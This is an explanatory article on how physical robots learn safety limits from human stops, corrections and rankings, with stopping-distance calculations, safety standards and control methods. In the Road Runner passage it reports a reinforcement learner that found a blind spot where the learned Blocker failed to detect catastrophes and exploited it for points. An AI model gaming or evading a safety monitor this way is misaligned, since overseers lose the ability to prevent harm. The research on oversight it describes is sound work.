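# Teaching safety limits to physical robots through human stops, corrections and rankings

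## What it means to teach a physical robot a safety limit

Many robots learn to move by trial and error, usually through reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher next time. A high score does not make a robot safe, and engineers often cannot list in advance everything the robot must avoid. A person beside the robot can supply some of what they left out by stopping it, nudging it, taking over the controls or comparing its runs afterwards. A learning algorithm then turns those signals into a limit on what the robot may do.

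Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full cup of hot coffee to someone at a table. The *state* is the situation at one instant, which here includes the arm's joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the cup, and the position of the person's hands and head. An *action* is the next command to the motors, and the *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action from what it senses. The *reward* is a score for the task, such as one point for delivering the cup minus a small amount for each second spent. A *safety limit*, which most papers call a constraint, is a condition on states or actions that must hold whatever the reward. In this example, the cup must stay within ten degrees of upright and the gripper must stay away from the person's face.

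Some safety limits can be written in a few lines of code. *ENPIRE* (2026), a system in which coding agents improve the policies of real robots, confines each robot to a fixed range of positions and motions. Leaving that range immediately fails the attempt and triggers an automatic reset. But nobody has a formula for how close a robot can safely come to a person who is reaching for a cup with one hand and turning to talk to someone else. Robots have to learn limits like that from people's reactions.

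### Four signals a person can give

A *stop* ends the robot's motion or its run. For example, someone might press a button as the robot swings a cup towards a child. The signal arrives during the run, delayed by the person's reaction time. It marks a moment as bad but doesn't show what the robot should have done instead. A single stop also doesn't show whether the problem was the cup's tilt, its speed or its distance from the child's head.

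A *correction* is a brief push or command that changes the robot's motion while the policy keeps running. Unlike a stop, it shows which way the motion should change, as when a person nudges the robot's forearm to the left. It doesn't show how close the robot came to doing harm, since people also nudge robots out of mild annoyance.

In a *takeover*, the person controls the robot for a while in place of the policy, perhaps with a joystick. This gives the learner the most data per event, because it records both the moment when the person lost confidence and a stretch of behaviour to copy. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier system, Sirius, that uses takeovers both as actions to imitate and as evidence of how much the human trusted the robot.

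The copied behaviour may not be good, though. *Q-OIL* (2026) had eight people with experience of operating robots remotely supervise a simulated robot while it trained. When they stepped in, their action had better long-run prospects than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. They stepped in because the robot was failing or making too little progress, so a takeover does not necessarily mean that the robot was doing something dangerous.

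A *ranking* is made after the runs are over. The person watches recordings of two runs and picks the better one. They have no time pressure and can see each run in full, including slow faults, such as a steady drip, that nobody would press a button for. But a ranking comes too late to prevent harm in those runs, and because it is relative, the preferred run may still be too unsafe to allow near a person. A safe/unsafe label on a recording also comes after the run, but it judges that run by itself.

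### Safe reinforcement learning in a simulator

Most research on safe reinforcement learning involves none of these signals and no robot either. An engineer writes a cost function next to the reward, and the policy trains in simulation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, give the standard form of the problem, which without discounting is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

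Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward and $c_t$ the cost at time step $t$, and $d$ the budget. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many runs, which is a problem because a single run can exceed the budget even when the average stays within it.

Suppose the cost is 1 for every time step in which the cup tilts too far, and the budget is an average cost of 1 per run. If a policy carries the cup perfectly in 95 of 100 runs but tilts it too far for 20 steps in each of the other five, its average cost is exactly 1. The policy satisfies the constraint even though it spills coffee on someone in five of the 100 runs.

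Real benchmarks are looser than that. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) note in *SB-TRPO* that work on Safety Gymnasium, a common set of simulated robot tasks, typically uses a budget such as 25. They accept such budgets for wear or battery use, where a little more or less does not matter, but reject them for collisions. Their own experiments set the budget to zero. On a task where a small robot must reach a goal among hazards, PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that raises the penalty for unsafe behavior whenever the policy exceeds its budget, still finished only 47% of its episodes without a violation. SB-TRPO reached 68%. Another method had the highest figure on that task, 88%, but its task score was negative.

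How small would an average have to be to rule out most bad runs? Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, supply the link. Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in a run. Every run with a violation has $N \ge 1$, so

$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N].$$

Holding the average below 0.01 unsafe steps per run is therefore enough to keep the chance of any violation below 1%. This budget is 2,500 times tighter than a budget of 25. But a policy can exceed it and still keep the chance of a violation below 1%. For example, a policy that goes wrong in one run out of 200, but takes 40 unsafe steps when it does, has a 0.5% chance of a violation and an average of 0.2 unsafe steps per run, 20 times the 0.01 budget.

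For a person near a hot cup, the probability usually matters more, but it is hard to train on. When Mestres and colleagues used the probability constraint directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal is sparse. They instead limited the average cost to a suitably small budget, trained the policies in simulation, and then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone. They acknowledge that the experiments did not meet some of the theorem's conditions, such as the number of runs required for each update.

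A budget also does not specify what happens during training. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms for the constrained problem meet the limit only once they have converged and may break it while they learn. Wagner and colleagues explicitly assume that training takes place where violations are safely contained. That assumption is fair in a simulator, where a spilled cup requires only a reset, the program can spill ten thousand cups to find the limit, and the simulation can pause while a person thinks. With a real arm, each of those violations means a burn or a broken cup.

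Staying within a safety limit while learning on a physical robot requires knowledge that learning in a simulator does not. Vignola and colleagues' method needs a bound on the error in its starting model of the robot, including any sim-to-real gap (the difference between a simulator and the physical machine). It also needs at least one policy that meets the cost limit under every model within that bound.

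### RLSF: learning the cost from labels

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, drop the assumption that someone can write the cost function. Their algorithm, RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback), takes the budget as given and learns the cost from safe/unsafe labels. Between training rounds, an evaluator looks at recorded runs, cut into segments, and marks a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. To reduce the evaluator's work, the algorithm presents only runs with enough unfamiliar states. It then copies each segment's label onto every state in the segment and trains a classifier on the labelled states.

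Copying labels this way sounds crude, since most states in a bad segment may be harmless. It works because the errors go in one direction. A truly unsafe state only ever receives the unsafe label, while a safe state collects both. Suppose a particular state and action turn up $g$ times in segments marked safe and $b$ times in segments marked unsafe. With enough data, the classifier's estimate of the chance that the pair is safe approaches

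$$\frac{g}{g+b}.$$

If that fraction is below one half, the learned cost is 1. The method can therefore mark a safe state as unsafe when it mostly appears alongside unsafe ones. If the labels contain no mistakes and cover every state the robot reaches, the method never marks an unsafe state as safe, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within budget also keeps the true cost within budget.

That limit is still a budget. On the goal-reaching task, it was 40 cost units per 1,000-step episode, with one unit per collision. The trained policy averaged 35.08, which counted as success in the experiment. On a task with a budget of zero and a single label for each 500-step run, the policy broke the limit in 1.9% of steps, or nine to ten steps per run. A script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels, and Chirra and colleagues say they have not yet tested noisy human feedback. On a real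 arm, the method would have a more basic problem, because an evaluator can label a spill only after it happens.

### Trial without Error

An experiment from 2017 set a stricter goal of no violations at all, from the first minute of learning. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had sketched the idea on a grid of squares with lava pits. When the learner chose a move into lava, the protocol blocked the move, left the learner where it was and gave it a penalty of at least 200 points. A short program played the human's part. The paper also shows that if the human's estimate of each action's value is off by at most $\beta$, a suitable blocking rule never blocks the best action and allows no action more than $4\beta$ worse than the best.

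Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, put real people in that position using Atari games. They defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle into a zone at the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, or losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked each catastrophic action the learner proposed, and the learner received a penalty each time. The team then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. They set its threshold to favour false alarms over misses and had it take over the blocking at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

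In Pong and Space Invaders, the learner played well without causing any catastrophes, while learners without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. The method worked less well in Road Runner, where the learner could earn extra points by dying at the right moment. After 16 million frames, it found a spot in the top corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect that it was about to die. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight, a fiftyfold improvement that still amounts to about 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

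A comparison in Pong is relevant to any plan to remove the safeguard once the robot has learned. A learner that was penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them never completely stopped causing them. As training continued, it forgot how bad they were and had to relearn it.

The human time required is the number of seconds per label, multiplied by the number of frames watched per catastrophe seen and the number of catastrophes needed. For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. The number of frames per catastrophe was low only because a beginner makes mistakes constantly. Once the learner had improved, it rose to around 100,000, and Saunders and colleagues calculate that starting from such a learner would have taken 110 days of labelling. RLSF's goal-reaching task used about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps, with a label for every step. At 0.8 seconds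 per label, that would take 73 days of nonstop labelling.

The scheme also depends on slowing the task until a person can judge each proposed action before it takes effect. The experimenters could do this in Atari, but it is rarely possible with a moving robot arm. At half a metre per second, the cup travels 40 centimetres in the 0.8 seconds that one judgement took, and cutting the command mid-swing may itself spill the coffee. Saunders and colleagues exclude real-world tasks that are intrinsically fast. They also chose only catastrophes that a last-moment action can avert, which rules out a cup already sliding off a tray.

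### Four claims that sound alike

Researchers who report that a robot has learned a limit safely may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

*Few violations during training* counts what happened while the robot learned. The usual measure divides the total cost by the number of steps, which can hide how long each unsafe stretch lasted. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) show two trajectories with similar totals whose longest unbroken unsafe stretches are eight steps and three. A robot that tilts a cup for eight steps in a row may empty it, while eight tilted steps scattered over a minute would spill drops. The count also doesn't show whether the finished policy is safe, since a robot may have a clean training record because a person stopped it every time.

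*A bounded miss rate* is an upper limit on the share of runs becoming unsafe in which the learned warning never fires. If the miss rate is 5% and one run in ten becomes unsafe, one run in 200 becomes unsafe without warning. If a new policy makes half the runs unsafe, that rises to one in 40, even with the same miss rate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past examples so that a chosen share of new ones falls within it, can supply such a bound. Gao and colleagues, who discuss the method as a way for robots to decide when to ask for help, caution that its guarantee assumes new cases come from the same distribution and does not certify physical safety. A warning can also fire too late to be useful.

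A much stronger claim is that the robot *stays inside a safe set*, meaning that if it starts in one of the set's states, it never leaves the set. From every state in the set, the robot must have an available action that keeps it there. An arm that is within its allowed region but moving too fast to stop before the edge doesn't meet this requirement. Engineers often establish that a robot will stay in the set with a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. The proof takes the set as given and assumes a correct model of the robot's motion, motors strong enough to carry out the required action, and commands that arrive on time.

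When the set came from a person, matching it shows only *agreement with one person's judgement*. A classifier that reproduces 99% of one supervisor's stops has learned that supervisor's judgement, including the mistakes, and the Road Runner labels contained enough mistakes to be worth correcting by hand. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, observe that work in this field often neglects the possibility that people give incorrect safety signals, and that several people around one robot may hold different values. Someone with a toddler on their lap will want more distance from the hot cup than the engineer who trained the arm. To find out how much more, researchers need judgements from people who did not teach the robot.

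## Checking whether a person can stop the robot in time

A person's stops can teach a robot only if they come early enough to prevent harm. An engineer can check this before the robot first moves, with a short calculation based on the robot's speed, its braking strength, and the time the person and the electronics take to react.

### The stopping distance

Suppose the arm carrying the coffee starts to swing towards someone's hand. The supervisor has to notice the movement, decide that it is dangerous and press the button. The signal then travels to the controller, which reads it at the start of its next cycle and applies the brakes. The total delay is

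$$T = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{press}} + t_{\text{signal}} + t_{\text{cycle}}.$$

If the arm moves at speed $v$ during the delay, it covers a distance of $vT$. It then brakes with a constant deceleration $a$. Braking takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/2a$. The whole stopping distance is therefore

$$d = vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With a delay $T$ of 0.8 seconds and a deceleration $a$ of 5 m/s², the arm needs about 0.21 metres to stop from 0.25 m/s, 0.9 metres from 1 m/s and 3.3 metres from 3 m/s. At 1 m/s, it travels 0.8 of the 0.9 metres before the brakes engage. Doubling the deceleration would shorten that stop by 0.05 metres, while reducing the delay by 0.1 seconds would shorten it by 0.1 metres. Braking accounts for more than half of the stopping distance only above a speed of $2aT$, which is 8 m/s here.

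The formula assumes a constant speed until braking starts, but a robot that is still learning may be speeding up. If the arm is moving at 0.25 m/s and accelerates at 1 m/s² throughout the delay, it reaches 1.05 m/s and needs 0.63 metres to stop, three times the distance above. Unless something else caps the speed, the engineer has to allow for the highest speed the robot could reach during the delay.

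Hard braking can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. When a cup slows at 5 m/s², the surface of the coffee tilts by about 27 degrees relative to the cup. To keep this tilt within 10 degrees, the arm can brake at no more than $g\tan 10^\circ$, or about 1.7 m/s². Its stopping distance from 1 m/s then grows from 0.9 to about 1.1 metres, and sloshing would require even gentler braking.

### How long the person takes

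The 0.8-second delay is how long Saunders and colleagues' researcher took to label one frame of a slowed-down Atari game. That person was already looking at the screen, expected frequent failures and knew exactly what counted as one. Someone supervising a robot may be looking elsewhere, or may need a moment to judge whether an odd movement is dangerous. The table shows how much a longer delay matters, still with braking at 5 m/s². The 0.1-second row represents an automatic system, and the two- and five-second rows illustrate a distracted supervisor.

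| Total delay | 0.25 m/s | 1 m/s | 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.03 m | 0.2 m | 1.2 m |
| 0.8 s | 0.21 m | 0.9 m | 3.3 m |
| 2 s | 0.51 m | 2.1 m | 6.9 m |
| 5 s | 1.26 m | 5.1 m | 15.9 m |

A supervisor may also fail to notice the danger, and then no clearance is large enough. People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Successful training makes the events rarer. At the labelling speed in Saunders and colleagues' Pong experiment, a person would see a catastrophe about every two minutes at first, but about every 22 hours once the learner had improved.

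A team can measure its supervisors' delay by staging harmless faults at random times during ordinary shifts and recording how long the robot takes to start braking after each one. Planning around the slowest of $n$ trials is safer than planning around the typical delay, which about half of all stops exceed. If conditions stay the same, the chance that the next stop will be slower than the slowest trial is at most $1/(n+1)$, which is 9% after ten trials and 1% after 99. If the faults were staged close together, supervisors would expect the next one and react faster than they normally do.

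Supervising from another room or city adds delay, because the video has to reach the supervisor and the stop command has to travel back. If the video takes 150 milliseconds and the command takes 50, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels another 20 centimetres in that time. The supervisor also sees the robot where it was 150 milliseconds ago, so a shrinking gap may look safer than it is.

If the connection drops, a stop command may never arrive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically when no validation signal arrives within a specified time. With a limit of 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at 1 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² would stop within 0.3 metres of the last signal. But the timer covers only the link it monitors, so if the video freezes while the command link keeps working,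 the robot continues to move but looks stationary to the supervisor.

Under the regulation, a remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may start it, stop it or send it to a safe position only while able to see its movement and working area, directly or through a device. The machine's own control system must still perform the safety functions when the supervisor gives an order.

### An arm, an egg and a learning update

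The controller can add its own delay, especially if the stop signal has to pass through the program that is learning. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a robotic arm that moved towards an egg at constant speed. Participants had to press a button to stop the arm as close to the egg as they could without touching it.

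In the main trials, pressing the button changed the state that a reinforcement learner observed from "normal" to "emergency". The motor stopped only when the learner then chose the stop action, as it had learned to do beforehand. The standard version of its algorithm, SARSA, observes the new state, chooses an action, updates what it has learned from the previous step, and only then carries out the chosen action. The alternative version carries out the action before updating. In a simulation that waits for the learner, the two versions learn the same policy.

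Travnik and colleagues added 50 milliseconds to each update to represent a larger learning system. An arm moving at 1 m/s would cover 5 centimetres in that time. Four people made 20 runs with each version, in random order and without knowing which was running. Learning before acting led to more than four times as many failed stops. When the learner acted first, the number of failures was about the same as with a hard-wired stop, which the participants had used in their ten practice runs each.

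Acting first did not remove the delay completely. In a separate experiment without a person, the emergency signal came at random moments and the added delay ranged up to half a second. The learner that acted first had a median reaction time of about half the added delay, because the signal usually arrived while it was still updating. With an added delay of half a second, the median was about a quarter of a second. The standard learner took about one full step longer to react.

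Ordinary simulation would have hidden this. Travnik and colleagues point out that most reinforcement learning software moves the simulated world forward only when the learner acts, so a slow update does no harm. A team that trains in simulation has to add the delay to find out whether it matters.

Robots that plan several movements ahead have a similar problem. Gao and colleagues describe robots that carry out one sequence of actions while computing the next, which requires a rule for when new observations should replace the old sequence. If a stop reaches only the policy, and a second of movement is already queued, the arm may finish that movement first. At 1 m/s, that adds another metre to the stopping distance. Both problems are avoided if the stop signal bypasses the policy and the learning program and goes straight to the part of the controller that brakes the motors.

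### Protections that don't wait for the supervisor

A speed cap is usually the simplest protection. Halving the speed halves the distance covered during the delay and cuts both the braking distance and the moving arm's kinetic energy to a quarter. The lower energy makes a collision less severe if the stop comes too late. A force cap limits how hard the robot can push once it touches someone. It would protect a person from being crushed against the table, but not from being burned by hot coffee.

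To keep the arm out of a region, a workspace limit must trigger a stop before the arm reaches the boundary. Checking only whether the arm has crossed the boundary detects a violation too late to prevent it. If the arm is moving at 1 m/s, the controller reacts in 20 milliseconds and the brakes slow the arm at 5 m/s², the arm travels 2 centimetres before braking starts and another 10 while braking. The limit must therefore trigger the stop when the arm is still at least 12 centimetres from the boundary.

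The policy, and whatever is training it, should not be able to change these limits. In *ENPIRE*, coding agents can rewrite the training code and try new learning methods, but they work through a fixed interface that includes the safety limits, the success check and the reset procedure. People first help the agents build and test that interface, and the agents can't edit it afterwards. Automatic checks also take time. One camera-based success check in *ENPIRE* ran in just under 150 milliseconds. If a safety check took that long, an arm moving at 1 m/s would travel about 15 centimetres before the check finished.

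An emergency stop button needs a person to press it, so it can't remove the delay before that person notices a problem. Engineers can, however, make everything that happens after the press independent of the learned policy. The European Union's regulation requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and treats it as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. An enabling switch allows motion only while someone holds it, so the robot stops if the supervisor lets go and walks away. It doesn't help if the supervisor keeps holding the switch while looking at a phone.

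### When cutting the power makes things worse

Cutting power can be a reasonable way to stop an arm bolted to a table if mechanical brakes lock the joints and the gripper keeps its hold. But a drone that loses power two metres above the floor hits the ground about 0.64 seconds later at more than 6 m/s. If it was flying forwards at 3 m/s, it also travels nearly two metres further and could hit the person who pressed the stop button. A safer stop would be to brake in the air, hover and then land, which requires power and a working controller.

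A humanoid has the same difficulty because it stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints. If its centre of mass is 90 centimetres above its feet and it stops balancing at a lean of two degrees, it will be well into a fall about a second later. It might instead finish its step, widen its stance and crouch. The robot may be unable to stop mid-stride, so the calculation should include the distance it travels while reaching a stable posture.

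The European Union's machinery regulation allows an operational stop that leaves the motors powered, provided that the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and may trigger protective movements where necessary. A power failure must not cause a moving part, or anything the machine is holding, to fall, so the coffee arm would have to keep its grip on the cup. Most aircraft are covered by aviation law instead.

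These stops need a backup because they rely on the controller, which may be what has failed. A drone can fly inside a net, and a humanoid can train in a harness that catches it when the motors lose power. Mestres and colleagues ran their policies on both types of robot, for which a stop button that only cut the power would have been a poor safeguard.

### The separation distance in ISO 13855

Engineers face a related problem when they decide how far from a machine to place a light curtain or another sensor that stops it when someone approaches. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of the international standard ISO 13855, calls this the separation distance. It is the minimum distance that keeps a person from reaching the danger before the machine has stopped being dangerous. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer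 of safety equipment, gives the formula:

$$S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z.$$

$K$ is the person's approach speed, set at 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand and 1,600 mm/s for walking. $T$ is the system's response time, which here includes the time the machine takes to stop. $D_{DS}$ allows for how far a hand or body can get past the sensor before triggering it, and $Z$ covers effects such as measurement error and weakening brakes. The result must be at least 100 mm.

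Suppose the control system takes 0.1 seconds to respond and the machine another 0.2 seconds to stop. Without the two supplements, a hand speed of 2,000 mm/s gives a distance of 600 mm. Because this is more than 500 mm, the engineer may use 1,600 mm/s instead. That gives 480 mm, which the engineer must raise to 500 mm.

If the machine itself moves and the direction of the person's approach is unknown, the 2024 edition adds a term for the machine's movement:

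$$S_M = v_0T - \frac{d}{2}t_m^2 + \frac{a}{2}t_{\text{SRP/CS}}^2.$$

Here $v_0$ is the machine's starting speed, $d$ its deceleration, $t_m$ the braking time, $a$ its possible acceleration (earlier, $a$ was the braking rate), and $t_{\text{SRP/CS}}$ the response time of the safety control system. For an arm moving at 1 m/s with the times above, a deceleration of 5 m/s² and no acceleration, $S_M$ is 0.2 metres. The earlier stopping-distance formula gives the same answer for a delay of 0.1 seconds. Adding the 0.48 metres the person walks gives a separation of 0.68 metres before supplements.

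The response time in ISO 13855 starts when the sensor triggers, so it doesn't include the time a supervisor takes to notice a problem. If a supervisor with a 0.8-second delay replaced the sensor, the same sum would come to 2.5 metres. The person at risk would walk 1.6 metres before the arm stopped, and the arm would travel the other 0.9 metres.

The ISO standard doesn't cover some of the dangers around the coffee robot. It is limited to protecting people aged 14 and over, and it excludes running, jumping, falling and hazards from ejected fluids. A toddler lunging for the cup and coffee flying out of it therefore need to be handled separately.

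### What the rules require of robots that learn

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. The contents list of its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), includes speed monitoring, limits on stopping time and distance, software limits on motion, and limits on power and force. A manufacturer can put these protections around a learned policy, but the main headings include no mention of machine learning and no separate requirements for learned policies.

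Standards New Zealand's summary of *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists flying robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public among the standard's exclusions. The standard would therefore not cover a robot serving coffee in a café. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that the standard's safety principles can still be useful for robots it doesn't cover.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this explicitly includes the learning phase. A machine whose behaviour evolves must also stay within its defined task and movement space,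 and people must be able to correct it at all times.

On a plain reading, a supervisor's stops could teach a robot to keep further from people than the manufacturer requires, but rankings from customers who prefer faster service could not teach it to come closer than the manufacturer's limit if that would be hazardous.

The rules are stricter when the learned component is the safeguard. The regulation has a special category for systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The UK government explains in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, that products in this category always need third-party assessment. A classifier that keeps learning from a person's stops and triggers the brakes would probably fall into this category, but learning to serve coffee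 under a fixed speed cap would not by itself put a policy there. It is less clear whether the category covers a classifier that stops learning before sale, because the regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving".

In July 2026, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the general AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must still add them through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, cautions in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what that legislation contains. The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet the high-risk threshold at present.

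### Running the check before the first trial

Suppose the arm is to carry coffee at 0.5 m/s, with 40 centimetres between its path and the place where a seated person rests their hands. With a supervisor's delay of 0.8 seconds and gentle braking at 1.7 m/s², it needs 47 centimetres to stop. That is too far, so the first remedy is to slow it down. Setting the stopping distance equal to the clearance $D$ and solving for speed gives

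$$v_{\max} = -aT + \sqrt{(aT)^2 + 2aD},$$

where $a$ is again the braking deceleration. The answer is 0.43 m/s, or 0.19 m/s if staged faults show that the supervisor sometimes takes two seconds. Some margin below these figures is sensible, since they leave no clearance at all.

Slowing the arm is enough only if the person's hands stay still. A hand reaching for the cup at 2 m/s moves 1.6 metres during the supervisor's 0.8-second delay. The next remedy is therefore an automatic layer that detects the hand and stops the arm. With a 0.1-second delay and the same gentle braking, this layer would need to detect the hand about 80 centimetres away if the arm were moving at 0.43 m/s, or about 33 centimetres away if the arm were moving at 0.1 m/s. The shorter distance fits within the clearance, but the supplements the standard adds to it could use up the remaining 7 centimetres.

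If the robot can't learn the task at such a low speed, the team should run the early trials in a simulation that includes the measured delays and braking limits. The first physical trials can then use an empty cup and a dummy in the chair. The team should measure the stopping distance again on the real arm with a full cup, because the extra weight, worn brakes or a slower controller can make it longer than the simulator predicted.

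## Choosing how the robot stores and enforces the limit

Before anyone teaches the robot, an engineer has to decide what a person's stops and corrections will change in its software. This feedback could move the boundary of a forbidden region, adjust a condition in a planner, or train a neural network that scores camera images. These options require different knowledge in advance and behave differently when every available action would break the limit.

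### Forbidden regions

The simplest form of limit is a set of states the robot must not enter, such as every gripper position within 15 centimetres of a person's face. The engineer chooses which measurements describe a state, and the robot learns the boundary of the set from people's stops, corrections and rankings. If the measurements leave out the tilt of a cup the robot is carrying, stops cannot teach it to keep the cup upright.

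Some limits don't need to be taught because an engineer can write them down. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) enforces written bounds on an arm's position and speed. It works with policies that start from random numbers and turn them into a sequence of movements through a series of small adjustments, and it shortens any adjustment that would cross a bound. A permitted sequence always exists because the process starts within the bounds and an adjustment can be shortened to zero. Every step in the experiments stayed within the written bounds, though this result doesn't cover limits that nobody wrote down. One policy's average task success also rose from 75.25% to 81.5%.

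An arm can also be outside the forbidden region but moving too fast to stop before it enters. The region doesn't specify what the arm should do then, so engineers combine it with a method that predicts the arm's motion.

### A constraint inside a planner

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action, then plans again. The safety limit becomes a condition on every step of the plan. For example, the planner might look for the fastest movement over the next second that keeps the cup at least 15 centimetres from the person's hand. The engineer supplies a model of how the arm moves, a forecast of where the hand will be and the general form of the condition. The human's feedback can set the 15-centimetre distance or replace it with a more complicated boundary.

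A planner that doesn't look far enough ahead can leave the robot unable to stop before a boundary. At 1 m/s, an arm that brakes at 1.7 m/s² needs 29 centimetres to stop. If the planner looks only 0.3 seconds ahead, it will accept a plan that starts braking about 22 centimetres from the boundary, because the arm hasn't crossed the boundary by the time the plan ends. A moment later, no plan can keep the arm within the limit. Engineers can prevent this by requiring every plan to end with the arm at rest. The arm can then stop within the limit by finishing its last plan, as long as the model is accurate and the hand stays where the planner predicted.

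If the hand suddenly moves closer, there may be no permitted plan, so the engineer has to decide beforehand what the arm does in that case. It could brake as hard as the cup allows. Alternatively, the planner could allow violations but penalize them heavily. This always produces a plan, but a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

### Control barrier functions

Unlike MPC, a control barrier function doesn't require the robot to plan a whole movement. The function $h$ is zero or positive on safe states and negative on unsafe ones. The robot may take an action only if

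$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the boundary, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary it is zero and may not fall at all.

Let $h$ be the distance in metres from the gripper to an obstacle, and let $\alpha$ be 2 per second. If the gripper approaches at speed $v$, then $\dot h = -v$ and the condition becomes $v \le 2h$. The gripper may approach at up to 0.6 m/s when it is 0.3 metres away, but only 0.2 m/s at 0.1 metres.

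The motors must be able to slow the arm quickly enough to follow this limit. An arm that approaches as fast as the condition allows must decelerate at $\alpha v$, which is 1.2 m/s² at 0.6 m/s. This is gentle enough for the coffee, which tilts by ten degrees at about 1.7 m/s². At 1 m/s the arm would have to decelerate at 2 m/s², so the engineer would have to choose a smaller $\alpha$ or cap the speed at 0.85 m/s. If the command to slow down arrives 0.1 seconds late, the arm exceeds the limit, because it is still moving at 0.6 m/s when it is 24 centimetres from the obstacle, where the limit is 0.48 m/s.

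Engineers often put the barrier condition in a *safety filter*, a layer between the policy and the motors that checks each proposed action. The filter passes an action that meets the condition and otherwise substitutes the closest one that does. To find that substitute, the filter needs a model of how actions change $h$. There may be no action that satisfies every condition if the arm has a hand on one side and a face on the other, or if the motors are too weak. The engineer then needs a separate fallback, such as braking.

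A robot can also learn the barrier function itself from people. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, trained a neural network to output positive values for states that people had shown to be safe and negative values for near-dangerous ones. The robot would have to pass through these near-dangerous states before doing harm, so nobody had to demonstrate an accident.

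Their filter samples a batch of actions from the policy and keeps those that meet the barrier condition. It uses the average of these safe actions or, if the average breaks the condition, the safe action closest to the average. If it finds too few safe actions, the filter widens its search and samples again. The published procedure repeats this until it finds enough, so it never returns an action in a state where no safe action exists.

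The team tested the filter on an arm that cut food with a knife close to a person. The knife never touched the person's arm in ten runs, while two imitation methods without the filter were dangerous in all ten. In a separate simulation where the correct answer was known, the learned function still marked 4.1% of unsafe states as safe. Training penalizes only values with the wrong sign, so the network, rather than anything the person showed it, determines how steeply $h$ falls near the boundary and therefore how fast the arm may approach.

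Yang and colleagues also asked twelve people to teach a robot to serve coffee. The robot replayed each person's demonstration and paused at four points. The person then moved an arm around the robot and tilted the cup to show what felt safe and unsafe. Later, each participant reached for a book while the robot put down a cup.

Some barriers used one person's data and others pooled everyone's. One participant said of a pooled barrier that "it felt like the robot was aiming the coffee cup to my face", while another found it too cautious. With a policy trained on everyone's demonstrations, the personal and pooled barriers were rated 35.4 and 35.3 out of 42 for safety. With policies trained on one person's demonstrations, they were rated 31.3 and 33.3. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the ratings didn't show which kind of barrier was better.

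### When failure can no longer be avoided

People usually label whether the harm has happened, such as whether the coffee has spilled. But once a cup has tipped past its balance point, it will spill whatever the arm does. The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened. The *unsafe set* contains those states and the ones from which the robot can no longer prevent the harm.

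Reachability analysis computes the unsafe set from the failure set and a model of how actions change the state. It starts with a margin $\ell(s)$, which is negative when state $s$ is a failure, and solves

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The safety value $V(s)$ is the worst margin the robot will encounter if it always takes the safest action. If it is negative, failure is unavoidable.

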